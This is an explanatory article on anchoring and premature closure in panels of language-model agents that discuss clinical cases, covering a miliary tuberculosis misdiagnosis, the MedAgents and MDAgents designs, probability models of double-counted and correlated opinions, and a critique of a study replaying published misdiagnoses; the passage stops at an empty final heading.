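# Premature closure and anchoring when AI agents debate clinical cases

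## The diagnostic biases and how a panel of AI agents reaches a diagnosis

Premature closure and anchoring are reasoning errors that doctors make when diagnosing patients. Anchoring means giving an early diagnosis or finding too much weight when later evidence arrives. Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before checking the reasonable alternatives. Since 2023, researchers have built AI systems in which a panel of agents discusses a patient's case and returns one answer, and the panel as a whole can make the same errors. Each agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) with a role, instructions and access to the discussion. The idea comes from hospital practice, where specialists confer on difficult patients and can catch each other's mistakes.

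*An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* (Mull, Reilly and Myers, 2015) describes a woman with diabetes, hypertension and rheumatoid arthritis who came to an emergency department with a cough and two months of worsening breathlessness. She spoke only Spanish. Her son gave the history without an interpreter and did not know all her medicines. Her chest X-ray suggested congested blood vessels in the lungs, and a blood marker that rises in heart failure was high. The emergency resident, a doctor in training, ordered a diuretic and handed her over to the night doctor with a diagnosis of a heart failure flare-up. The first problem list on the ward also gave heart failure, with no alternative.

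On the third day two junior residents suggested a lung disease instead. The attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, dismissed the idea, and they did not raise it again. On the fourth day her old medication lists arrived. For three to four months she had been receiving infliximab, an arthritis drug that suppresses the immune system and can let dormant tuberculosis break out. An ultrasound of her heart turned out normal, and a CT scan showed innumerable nodules one or two millimeters across. She had miliary tuberculosis, which spreads through the blood and seeds the lungs with such nodules, and she died two weeks after treatment began. (A panel of agents has since had a try at the same case, in a study by Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*.)

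### Framing, anchoring and premature closure

A differential diagnosis is a list, usually ranked, of the diagnoses still considered possible for a patient. This woman's list had only one diagnosis for three days, though Mull and colleagues point out that it should have included a blood clot in the lungs and pulmonary tuberculosis.

A framing effect is a change of diagnosis caused by how the case is presented, with the relevant facts unchanged. Here the trouble started with the handover, which listed heart failure next to the patient's diabetes as though it were part of her history, although nobody had confirmed it. If the resident had described an elderly woman with a cough, weight loss, low oxygen and an unknown arthritis treatment, the night doctor would have had much the same facts and quite possibly a different first thought.

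The team showed anchoring when it kept treating heart failure as the diagnosis even though several findings should have made it less likely. Her cough persisted despite the diuretic, the weight loss did not fit, and the senior radiologist's reading of the X-ray mentioned faint, scattered opacities. It also showed premature closure, because once it had a diagnosis, it did not look for another. UCSF's *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence* describes premature closure as taking a working diagnosis for the final one.

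Anchoring and closure often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A doctor can anchor without closing, by ordering test after test and reading every result as support for the first idea (usually called confirmation bias). Closure without anchoring happens when a doctor weighs all the findings fairly and reaches a plausible diagnosis, but never asks what else would explain them. This case followed the common sequence, in which the frame suggested a first diagnosis, anchoring kept it from being revised, and closure ended the search. Mull and colleagues regard all the biases they found in the case as routes to premature closure.

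Bias and missing information both contributed to the mistake. The team did not learn about the infliximab until the fourth day, and the heart ultrasound ordered on day one had been sitting unread in a cardiologist's queue. Doctors who reasoned perfectly from the same incomplete record might also have started with heart failure, but they would have listed more possible diagnoses.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974 and framing in 1981. In their anchoring experiments, people's numerical estimates stayed too close to an arbitrary starting number. In their framing experiments, people chose differently between the same options depending on whether the wording counted lives saved or lives lost. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry brought these and many other biases into medicine in lists written for clinicians, including the 2003 article from which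 Mull and colleagues take their definitions. Croskerry defines anchoring as the tendency to lock onto salient features of a case too early and then fail to adjust. This is looser than the original definition, because an experimenter can measure how far a numerical estimate moved, but someone has to judge how much adjustment a diagnosis needed.

Graber and colleagues (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, studied 100 diagnostic errors involving internists, drawn from autopsy discrepancies, quality-assurance work and voluntary reports. They reviewed the records and interviewed the doctors where they could. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. Seven were nobody's fault. In the other 93, the team counted 548 contributing factors, almost six per case. Cognitive factors played a part in 74% of the cases and faults in the system, such as poor communication, in 65%,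 so many cases had both. Premature closure was the most common cause. Because the study included only known errors, it cannot show how often doctors stop early and are right, which must happen often.

Some evidence also supports the order in which the biases appear. In *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, Croskerry and Campbell (2021) reviewed 30 emergency-department misdiagnoses with the doctors involved. They found anchoring in 16 cases, premature closure in 10 and framing in 8, and noted where each bias came in the sequence. The average position was 1.7 for anchoring, 1.9 for framing and 3.9 for premature closure. However, the reviewers knew how each case had ended, and both clinical chiefs who evaluated the cases taught this subject. Croskerry and Campbell call every bias on their list only "probable". A pilot study with simulated patients, *Immersive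 high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, observed errors as they happened rather than in hindsight, and found that anchoring was associated with premature closure and with delay in reaching the correct diagnosis.

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to measure closure directly by timing readers. They gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some of which contained a conspicuous finding that pointed to the wrong disease. Average accuracy was 27% without the finding, 17% when it came at the end and 11% when it came at the beginning, though the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The students also read faster when the finding came first, at 0.44 seconds per word against 0.49. The instructions told them to work quickly and that first impressions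 are often correct, so the effect may be smaller in calmer conditions.

Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, doubts that a bias is needed to explain the experiment's results. To the student, the misleading finding is one more piece of clinical information, and a program that calculated probabilities correctly would also shift toward the wrong disease when given it. That seems right about the drop in accuracy, but it does not explain why only an early finding shortened reading times. Norman concedes that a correct calculation would give the same result in either order. Al Essa and colleagues consider premature closure a consequence of the confidence that an early, misleading finding creates, rather than a bias. This view is useful for a panel of agents because it directs attention to whatever made the first diagnosis so convincing.

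### How a panel works, step by step

Two early systems serve here as reference designs. *MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and *MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) followed five months later, running mainly on GPT-4. Those models are long out of date, but later panels mostly vary the same procedure: assign roles, collect first opinions, share them, revise in rounds, stop, and write up one answer. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) divided the work into comprehension, discussion and synthesis, and found failures in all three.

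Before any discussion, a moderator agent in MDAgents triages the case as low, moderate or high complexity. Low-complexity cases, which cover common acute illnesses and stable chronic conditions, go to a single agent whose first answer is final. Framing can therefore prevent a case from being discussed. For example, a handover that presents a breathless woman as a known heart-failure patient can make her case seem routine. Kim and colleagues tested the triage on 25 exam questions, solving each one ten times at every level, and estimated that the moderator picked the most accurate level about 81% of the time. They did not test it on cases with a misleading presentation.

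In MedAgents, the model picks five medical fields for the question and two for the answer options, then creates an expert agent for each field. In MDAgents, a recruiter agent picks the specialists and decides how they communicate, including who ranks above whom. The wording of the case can also affect who joins the panel, since a recruiter that receives the words "heart failure" will probably pick a cardiologist and may well leave out an infectious disease specialist. Specialist titles do have some effect. With GPT-3.5, six MedAgents experts from different fields scored 64.1% on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, compared with 59.2% for six from the same field. But every MedAgents expert is the same model under a different instruction, so a title adds no knowledge that the model lacked.

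In MedAgents, five experts each analyze the question separately. They are instructed to highlight whatever they find "most alarming or noteworthy", which is close to Croskerry's description of anchoring. The two experts on the answer options then receive all five analyses before they write anything, so they start from whatever the first five fixed on.

Another MedAgents agent condenses the analyses into one report with two headings, one for key knowledge and one for the overall analysis. The report has no heading for a ranked differential, so a diagnosis that only one expert mentioned can easily be lost, and the summary frames the case for everyone who reads it. MDAgents lets its agents talk to each other more freely. Each agent sees its teammates' opinions, chooses whom to address and is instructed to present its view in a way that will convince the other agent. This may spread a confident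 first guess just as easily as a good argument.

**Rounds of revision.** A round is one pass in which the agents read each other's statements and may revise their own. In MedAgents, each expert votes yes or no on whether the report is consistent with its opinion, and those who vote no propose changes. One published example concerns a student with monthly attacks of chest discomfort, shaking and sweating, who avoids leaving home for fear of having one in public. The first report recommended citalopram and propranolol. The cardiology and neurology experts voted no, and the revised report recommended citalopram alone, the correct answer. Voting can therefore fix an error, but the formula for the vote includes only the report and the expert's role, not the case itself. If the report has left out a finding such as weight loss, nothing at this step puts it back.

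In MDAgents, the moderator steps in after a round without agreement, reviews the discussion and gives each agent feedback. Adding this review raised average accuracy from 71.8% to 77.6%. But if the moderator has anchored, its feedback passes the anchor to every agent on the panel. The most complex cases instead go to a series of teams that write reports, each building on the previous team's work. Hospital handovers work in much the same way, and the result is a bias that Mull and colleagues list as diagnostic momentum, in which a label gets harder to remove each time someone passes it on.

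MedAgents stops when every expert votes yes, or after five attempts. MDAgents stops when the agents' opinions match, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. The term premature closure applies most naturally to this step, because both rules let a panel stop once it agrees, even if no agent has checked the alternatives. If every agent initially proposes heart failure, the panel can stop after one round.

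Kim and colleagues used entropy to measure agreement, H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the share of agents that give answer x. For a panel of three, H is about 1.58 when all three disagree, 0.92 when two agree, and 0 when all three agree. H fell over the rounds, which they took as a sign that the agents were integrating information. That may be right, but H is also 0 when all three agents agree on the wrong disease, so a fall in H doesn't show that the panel is getting closer to the correct diagnosis.

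**Synthesis.** Finally, one agent, here called the synthesizer, turns the discussion into the panel's answer. Papers call it the moderator, decision maker or meta agent. In MedAgents it gets the question, the options and the final report, so it could in principle notice that the report had ignored something. In MDAgents it gets the discussion or the team reports and may decide by majority vote. A synthesizer that follows the majority can drop a correct minority diagnosis even if every earlier step preserved it.

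Most of the benefit of a panel seems to come before the agents discuss the case. Tang and colleagues added the MedAgents steps one at a time on MedQA. Accuracy was 55% when the model was asked to reason step by step, then rose to 62% with separate expert analyses and 65% with a summary report. The consultation itself, in which the agents vote in rounds, raised accuracy to 67%, adding two points of the total 12-point gain.

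The agents in both designs also had an advantage over the doctors in the tuberculosis case, because they chose from a fixed set of possible answers. If tuberculosis is one of the options, the agents don't have to think of it themselves. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this format differs from real diagnosis, and it probably makes premature closure look rarer than it would with open questions.

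### What is not one of these biases

A wrong diagnosis may also simply result from the doctor or model not knowing enough medicine. For example, a physician lacks knowledge if they never learned that a normal chest X-ray does not rule out a clot in the lung, but not if they know it and fail to think of it. Among doctors, lack of knowledge appears to be the less common problem. Graber and colleagues found faulty knowledge to be uncommon, and Croskerry and Campbell identified definite gaps in only five of their 30 cases.

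Al Essa and colleagues, however, argue that lack of knowledge makes people susceptible to bias. They cite their own earlier experiments, in which misleading information had no effect on physicians who knew the findings that separate look-alike diseases. Both positions can be true if the knowledge that matters is knowledge of these distinguishing findings. A doctor may know tuberculosis well and still not know how to tell it from heart failure on a blurry X-ray.

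The evidence is harder to interpret for language models. Tang and colleagues examined 40 wrong answers from MedAgents and attributed 77% of them to problems with domain knowledge. But that figure combines cases where the model lacked the knowledge with cases where it had the knowledge but failed to retrieve or apply it, and anchoring would look like the second kind. None of their four error categories covered fixing on an early answer, so they could not have identified anchoring. A better test is to give the same model the same case without the misleading handover. If it then gets the diagnosis right, it already had the knowledge it needed.

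Conformity means changing an answer because others hold a different one, so an agent that conforms gives up its first diagnosis, whereas an anchored agent keeps it. Five agents can agree on heart failure without conformity if each read the same slanted handover and drew the same conclusion alone. They can also agree because one agent started with tuberculosis, saw four colleagues write "heart failure" and switched. The final transcript may look the same in both cases, so a study has to record each agent's answer before it sees the others'. In the tuberculosis case, the two junior residents fell silent after their senior dismissed the idea, which Mull and colleagues call blind obedience. Nobody recorded whether they also changed their minds.

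All of these names describe behavior. It is reasonable to call it anchoring when an agent keeps its first diagnosis against the evidence, but the cause may not be the same as in a doctor. Explanations of human bias involve limited working memory and mental shortcuts, and the conditions that Croskerry and Campbell noted most often were fatigue and lack of sleep. A language model does not get tired, but it may stick to an early diagnosis because of patterns in its training text, instructions to defend a position, or the diagnosis's place in the prompt. The labels are unreliable even for doctors, since, as Norman notes, attempts to get reviewers to agree on which biases are present in a case have failed. With agents, though, researchers can rerun the same case as often as they like, reordering the findings or removing the colleagues' opinions, to see whether the diagnosis changes.

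## Why early and repeated opinions mislead a panel: the probability theory

An agent can weigh each opinion sensibly and still end up far too confident if it underestimates how much those opinions depend on one another. Probability theory shows how large this error is and why an overconfident panel tends to skip the test that would have corrected it.

### One opinion counted three times

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should shift a belief. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

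odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one diagnosis divided by its probability under the other. Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 4/5, or 80%.

Suppose a panel is choosing between heart failure and tuberculosis for a patient like the woman in the first section, and starts at even odds. (The numbers in this example are invented.) One agent says heart failure. Such agents say this four times as often when the patient has heart failure as when she has tuberculosis, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and belief in heart failure should rise to 80%. Two more agents then read that statement and repeat it. They have added no evidence, but a panel that treats the three statements as independent multiplies the odds by 4 × 4 × 4. Finally, a test gives a result that is ten times as likely under tuberculosis as under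 heart failure.

| Stage | Repeats ignored | Repeats counted as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |
| First opinion | 4 to 1 (80%) | 4 to 1 (80%) |
| First repeat | 4 to 1 (80%) | 16 to 1 (94%) |
| Second repeat | 4 to 1 (80%) | 64 to 1 (98.5%) |
| Test, 10 to 1 against | 0.4 to 1 (29%) | 6.4 to 1 (86%) |

After the repeats, the panel's odds for heart failure are 16 times too high, and they stay that way whatever evidence arrives later. A panel that counted correctly would switch to tuberculosis after any result stronger than 4 to 1 against heart failure, but this panel needs one stronger than 64 to 1. An observer would call that anchoring, even though the panel gave the test its full weight.

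If the panel also has a rule to stop at 95% (odds of 19 to 1), the first repeat leaves it just short of that limit. The second takes it past, so the panel closes before anyone orders the test.

Early opinions have an advantage because agents can only repeat what someone has already said, and because a stopping rule cuts off whatever would have come later. Double counting alone does not favor early opinions, since multiplication gives the same result in any order.

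*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term correlation neglect for this mistake of treating agreement as independent corroboration. Discarding every repeat can also be a mistake, since colleagues seldom copy each other exactly. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much a repeat should count when reports from one source are each right 65% of the time and their errors overlap to a known degree. If the correlation between reports is 0.3, a second agreeing report counts as 0.53 of an independent one and a third as 0.18. At 0.6, these values drop to 0.24 and 0.03, and exact copies add nothing. In the example above, where agents are right 80% of the time, the same model with a correlation of 0.3 gives odds of about 9 to 1 after three opinions. The test would then make the two diagnoses nearly equally likely.

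Some current models can do this arithmetic. Shao and colleagues told each model exactly how correlated the reports were. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports are worth 1.70 independent ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave them that weight. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them at 2.64, and it weighted three exact copies at 2.91 instead of 1.

Clinical panels don't get that information, though, and a model may fail to use what it knows. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 which of two papers reported a new, independent trial. It answered correctly ten times out of ten for each of three medical claims. When asked in a separate prompt to weigh the evidence for the same claims, it marked a second paper from the same trial as independent support five times out of five. Telling the model to group papers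 by trial cut this error from four in five to none for each of two further claims, so the problem looks fixable where someone can label the sources.

### A misconception that every agent shares

Agents can depend on each other without exchanging a word, for instance because they are copies of one model. Take three agents who each choose correctly between two diagnoses 80% of the time, and who err independently:

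- all three right: 0.8³ = 0.512
- all three wrong: 0.2³ = 0.008
- share of unanimous votes that are wrong: 0.008 / (0.512 + 0.008) = 1.5%

This is the 64 to 1 of the earlier example, and here the panel has earned it.

Now suppose that in 15% of cases all three have the same misconception and give the same wrong answer. To keep each agent's accuracy at 80% overall, they must be right in 0.80/0.85 = 94.12% of the remaining cases, where they still err independently:

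- all three right: 0.85 × 0.9412³ = 0.709
- all three wrong: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.0588³ = 0.150
- share of unanimous votes that are wrong: 0.150 / (0.709 + 0.150) = about 17%

A single agent is wrong 20% of the time, so a unanimous vote is only slightly more reliable than one agent's opinion. The panel also agrees more often, in 86% of cases instead of 52%. With five independent agents, the share of unanimous votes that are wrong falls to 0.1%, but with five agents who share the misconception it rises to 19%, because the extra agents sometimes dissent from a correct answer but never from the misconception.

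The guess that agents share a misconception in 15% of cases implies a correlation of 0.71 between any two agents' errors. This is slightly above the range of 0.53 to 0.69 that *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports for agents running on GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama, three models from different companies. That task was not medical, but even a correlation of 0.53 would correspond to a shared misconception in about 12% of cases, and 15% of unanimous votes would be wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 for repeated answers from the same model. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) found that 13.4% of one system's unanimous votes on medical exam questions were wrong.

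*TRACE* (2026) applies a standard approximation to panels of language models. The effective panel size is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation of their errors. When ρ is 0.71, three agents are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1.4.

### Debate as a martingale

The agents discussed so far only vote or repeat each other. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, modeled agents that revise their answers over several rounds. They proved that under certain assumptions each agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

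Their model works much like an urn. Say the patient has tuberculosis, and each agent's urn holds two balls marked tuberculosis and three marked heart failure, so its belief in the right answer is 40%. Each agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. All five agents then see all five answers, and each adds one matching ball to its urn per answer. On average two of the five answers are tuberculosis, which makes the new belief (2 + 2)/(5 + 5), or 40% again. In general, with S balls in the urn, N answers and a belief of p:

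expected new belief = (S × p + N × p) / (S + N) = p

A single panel's belief can still move in either direction. If all five agents draw heart failure, belief in tuberculosis falls from 40% to 20%, and if four draw tuberculosis, it rises to 60%. Averaged over many panels, shifts toward the correct diagnosis and shifts away from it cancel out.

The urn also behaves rather like an anchored panel. An answer in the first round is one ball in ten, but by the fifth round the urn holds thirty balls and a new answer barely changes the mix. First-round answers also affect what every agent draws afterward. With each round, the agents therefore become more fixed in their views but no more accurate on average. They are double counting again, because they treat answers that all came from one shared belief as new evidence.

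The proof assumes that agents start with identical beliefs, all see each other's answers, speak simultaneously, and update by counting answers, regardless of the arguments given for them. Choi and colleagues show that the result can fail when agents sit in a line or a ring and see only their neighbors' answers. The proof also doesn't cover a panel that has a senior agent or receives a test result halfway through.

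If the theory is right, most of the benefit of a panel should come from voting on the first answers, before any discussion. Choi and colleagues tested this with five agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, across seven sets of questions. A single agent averaged 72.1%. A vote on the first answers scored 76.9%, while a vote after two rounds of debate scored 73.8% and a vote after five rounds 70.5%. On the 272 questions about professional medicine, the agents' average accuracy stayed at 80% through all five rounds, as the theory predicts. Debate scored a point higher than the plain vote on those questions, though with Llama-3.1-8B the vote scored at least three points higher. The theory fits poorly elsewhere. On formal logic, the Qwen agents fell from 49% to 40%, when the theory predicts no change on average.

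Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, offers a simple model that allows for such drift. If each round corrects a wrong agent with probability a and misleads a right one with probability b, accuracy moves toward a/(a + b). With a at 20% and b at 10%, that limit is 67%. A panel that starts at 80% drops to 76% after one round, even though discussion is twice as likely to correct a wrong agent as to mislead a right one, because right agents outnumber wrong ones four to one. The model assumes that a and b don't depend on how many colleagues are right, which is hard to believe.

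Debate can improve on the martingale only if correct answers carry more weight than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues first used the known correct answers to make any agent that reached one keep it for the rest of the debate. Average accuracy rose to about 83%, but a real panel does not know which answer is correct. They then tried two methods that do not require this knowledge. In one, agents keep an answer that matches the majority, and in the other they adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised the accuracy of two-round debate from 73% to 76%, still slightly below the plain vote. Both would also reinforce a wrong diagnosis if the majority had anchored on it.

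Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried two other changes. They drew ten first answers and picked the five that differed most, which raised the chance that at least one was correct from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B. This gives the debate a better start but leaves the martingale in place. They also trained agents to state their confidence and consider that of others, and proved that belief then drifts toward the truth if confident answers are more often correct. With both changes, Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.2% on the professional medicine questions, against 80.9% for a plain vote. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proves a similar theorem for agents trained to criticize what they read. The condition in the confidence theorem fails when agents share a misconception, because they may then be confident and wrong together.

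Hu and colleagues (2025) prove a more optimistic theorem, in which debate beats voting. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the two results are compatible. Hu's theorem requires at least one first answer to fit the truth better than any alternative, and debate then amplifies that answer. If every agent wrongly opens with heart failure, there is no such answer to amplify.

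### Premature closure as a stopping problem

At some point a panel has to choose between answering and gathering more information, which decision theory calls a stopping problem. Even an informative test is worth doing only if some possible result could change the choice of treatment.

In the earlier example of a panel with one real opinion and two repeats, the correct probability of heart failure is 80%. We assume that the panel treats whichever disease is likelier and that the available test is right in 10 of 11 patients with either disease. If the panel treats at once, it is right 80% of the time. If it tests first, a result for tuberculosis lowers the probability of heart failure to 29%, and the panel switches treatment. Its treatment therefore matches the test result in either case and is right 91% of the time. The test adds 11 correct treatments per hundred such patients, which the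 panel can weigh against the cost and the delay.

A panel that wrongly puts the probability of heart failure at 98.5% would see no value in the same test. Even the result that counts most strongly against heart failure would leave the probability at 86%, and the treatment would not change. Given that estimate, the panel would be correct to treat any drawback of the test as a reason to skip it.

A fixed confidence limit such as 95% also ignores the stakes. Suppose missing tuberculosis does nine times as much harm as missing heart failure. The panel should then treat tuberculosis whenever its probability exceeds 10%. An adverse test result would raise even the overconfident panel's probability of tuberculosis from 1.5% to 13.5% and change its treatment, so the test may be worth ordering. A panel that compared treatments would have kept the case open, even though its confidence exceeded the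 limit.

Stopping early can also be right. If the only available test could shift the odds by no more than a factor of two, a correctly calculated probability of 80% would fall no lower than 67%, and a panel that treats the more likely disease would not change its treatment. Closure is premature when the panel skips a test that could have changed its decision and whose drawbacks were acceptable.

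Another round of discussion is a poor substitute for such a test. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all the agents read the same record, their discussion cannot contain any information about the answer that the record lacked. Discussion can still help an agent notice a finding it had overlooked.

MedAgents and MDAgents do not calculate probabilities, so they have to treat agreement as high confidence. By the earlier arithmetic, a unanimous vote of three is 98.5% likely to be right if the agents err independently, but only about 83% if they share the misconception. In the system that Yoa and colleagues built, the lead agent consults another agent only when its own word probabilities indicate low confidence. This saves computing, but no other agent checks the lead agent's answer when it is confident but wrong.

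### Limits of the theory

These formulas don't give the size of the effects in a real panel. For the double-counting example, a researcher would need to know how often an agent names heart failure in patients who have it and in patients who don't, and how much its opinion depends on what its colleagues wrote. Both presumably vary with the disease, the model and the prompt. The urn model also leaves out argument. An agent that drops heart failure because a colleague has spotted infliximab on the medication list has a better reason than a count of opinions. Agents also change their minds without input from colleagues. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o agents changed 37% of their answers to disputed questions when they reconsidered alone.

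The theory also cannot identify which early agreements are correct. Even with the shared misconception, about 83% of unanimous votes are right, but nothing in the vote itself distinguishes them from the wrong ones. A panel that reopened every unanimous vote would mostly re-examine correct diagnoses, and would probably abandon a few of them.

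## Replaying published misdiagnoses with a panel of agents

Doctors sometimes publish their misdiagnoses as case reports, which describe the patient, the wrong first diagnosis and the eventual correct one. In an early study of agents and named diagnostic biases, Ke and colleagues replayed 16 misdiagnoses, 15 of them published, with panels of GPT-4 Turbo agents to test whether discussion would lead the agents to the disease the doctors had missed. *A Survey of LLM-based Agents in Medicine* (2025) lists the work among systems that reduce cognitive bias in diagnosis. The panels corrected most of the mistakes, but the study's design made correction much easier than it would be on a hospital ward.

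### Cases, roles and scoring

Ke and colleagues searched the medical database PubMed for case reports that mention cognitive bias. Of the 162 they found, 37 had enough detail to attempt a diagnosis, a clear final answer, a disease that is not rare, and a mistake that the report's own authors blamed on bias. They used 15 of the 37, which they call a representative sample, but they don't say how they chose them. One is the tuberculosis case from the first section. Because the published reports might have been in GPT-4 Turbo's training data, they added a sixteenth case that had never been on the internet, from a critical care doctor's own practice.

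Each case stopped at the doctors' first diagnosis and left out any later tests or treatment. Ke, Yang and colleagues also removed the doctors' wrong diagnosis so that the model would make its own, according to the study's January 2024 preprint, *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy through Multi-Agent Conversations*. Written descriptions replaced X-rays and other images, so if the doctors had misread an X-ray, the agents could receive the misreading as a fact.

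The smallest panel had three agents. A junior resident gave the first diagnosis and, after the discussion, the final one. The researchers instructed this agent to make quick assumptions but accept feedback. They instructed a second junior resident to play devil's advocate by pointing out findings that did not fit the first diagnosis and suggesting alternatives. A recorder wrote the summary.

The second panel added a specialist in the field each case called for. The third instead added a senior doctor agent to name the biases in the juniors' reasoning and ask them open-ended questions. Ke and colleagues also tried panels of five or more, but the fifth agent never contributed usefully to the conversation, however they changed the prompts.

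Each panel discussed each of the 16 cases five times, for 80 discussions per panel. A panel's final answer was two diagnoses, and it counted as correct if either matched the published one. Three doctors, each with at least five years' experience, read the same cases and gave a leading diagnosis plus two alternatives. In the table, the doctors' first figure counts only the leading diagnosis, and their final figure counts all three.

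| | First diagnosis correct | Final answer correct | P value against doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 0 of 80 | 51 of 80 (64%) | 0.10 |
| Four, with specialist | 0 of 80 | 55 of 80 (69%) | 0.03 |
| Four, with bias-checking agent | 0 of 80 | 61 of 80 (76%) | 0.002 |
| Doctors | 13 of 48 (27%) | 23 of 48 (48%) | |

### A collapsed lung and three failures

*Breaking Bias* (Brown, Nazeer and colleagues, 2023) describes a tall, slender 27-year-old woman who came to an emergency department with sudden, sharp pain in the left side of her chest and shortness of breath. Before meeting her, the emergency doctor had seen her heart tracing, which suggested fluid around the heart. The pain eased when she sat forward, which also suggested fluid, but an ultrasound found none. After a positive D-dimer, a blood test that can indicate a clot, the doctor settled on pulmonary embolism, a clot in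 the lung, and started her on a blood thinner.

The doctor had misread her chest X-ray as normal, and the ward team then did the same. The next morning a radiologist reported a three-centimeter pneumothorax, a pocket of air around the lung that makes it collapse. The radiologist had received only a brief history, with no suspected diagnosis.

In the replay, the agents read that the X-ray showed no acute abnormality. The first agent also diagnosed pulmonary embolism. The devil's-advocate agent then had to look for findings that a clot would not explain, and the bias-checking agent had to question how the first agent had reached its conclusion. In all five runs, this panel's two final diagnoses included pneumothorax. In the preprint, it ranked pneumothorax first in three of five runs.

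Ke and colleagues describe this as identifying a pneumothorax that the clinicians had overlooked, which is generous because the agents never saw the X-ray. The agents suggested a pneumothorax even though the film was reported as normal. That suggestion could still have been useful if it had led someone to look at the film again. But Symptomate, an AI symptom checker much simpler than the panel, did about as well. When Brown and colleagues entered the woman's symptoms, it gave pulmonary embolism and pneumothorax as possible conditions, which would have counted as correct under the panel's scoring rule.

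In the preprint's case-by-case results, the panel with the bias-checking agent solved 12 cases in all five runs, one in four runs, and three in none. One of the three was the woman with miliary tuberculosis. The cut-off should have kept her infliximab treatment from the agents, so they may have failed because they didn't know about it, though Mull and colleagues thought tuberculosis belonged on her list of possible diagnoses even without that information. The other two were a wheezing toddler with heart failure, whose doctors treated her for asthma, and a woman with abdominal pain after an abortion, whose doctors diagnosed a womb infection when part of her bowel had lost its blood supply.

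These results also suggest that the panel's correct diagnoses did not come simply from memorized reports. At least 12 of the 15 reports had been published by April 2023, when GPT-4 Turbo's training data ends, but the two oldest, from 2015 and 2017, are among the three failures, and the panel solved the unpublished case every time. Memorization would be a bigger concern in a replay with current models, because the journal article prints the wrong and right diagnoses side by side and may be in the training data of any model trained since late 2024.

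### What the instructions did

GPT-4 Turbo got none of its 80 first diagnoses right, which is odd because doctors reading the same cases got 27% right. The instruction to make quick assumptions probably hurt, and Ke and colleagues had picked the cases because they had misled someone. The researchers may also have supplied the first diagnosis, since the prompt in the preprint describes the agent as a junior doctor who has already "presented your initial diagnosis as stated below". But they report removing the doctors' diagnoses so that the model would make its own. The first diagnoses were almost identical from run to run (a kappa of 0.988, where 1 is perfect agreement), which could happen whether the model made them or was given them.

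In either case, 0% is a poor estimate of what GPT-4 Turbo could do alone. In a letter about the study, *Advantages and Inconveniences of a Multi-Agent Large Language Model System*, Bousquet and Beltramin (2025) ask for a comparison with a single model. They suggest using tree of thought, in which the model explores several lines of reasoning and can go back on its first choice. They also ask how much text each panel generated, since the extra discussion costs money and a busy doctor might ignore it. *AI Consilium* (2026) similarly argues that the gains of other medical panels do not establish that interaction between agents caused them. Some of the revisions might have happened without any discussion, as in Hao and colleagues' experiment.

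More importantly, the preprint's prompts required the first agent to end the discussion by giving "the two most probable differential diagnoses, excluding initial diagnosis". The bias-checking agent had the same instruction. Because the panel had to abandon its first diagnosis whatever the other agents said about it, its change of mind is not evidence that argument overcame anchoring or premature closure.

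Since every first diagnosis was wrong, the instruction also eliminated one wrong answer without any risk of eliminating the right one. Once a clot is excluded, few likely diagnoses remain for a young woman with sudden chest pain, and pneumothorax is one of them. The journal article describes the first agent more loosely, as free to reconsider. But if the final prompts kept the preprint's wording, the same problem affects all three panels.

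The panel also had an easier task than the team in the tuberculosis case, where the senior doctor defended the wrong diagnosis. In the replay, the agent with the wrong diagnosis was a junior doctor told to be receptive, and the senior doctor's role was to encourage doubt. The study shows that an agent will revise a hasty diagnosis when its instructions favor revision. An agent that has settled on heart failure and is told to defend that diagnosis might behave quite differently.

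It is also unclear how well the bias-checking agent recognized bias. The preprint reports no inappropriate accusations of bias in 80 discussions. But the agent was told to name every bias it saw, and every case came from doctors who already blamed the error on bias, so an accusation of anchoring would nearly always have seemed apt. A useful check would be to give the agent sound diagnoses and count how often it found bias in them.

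### How far the numbers go

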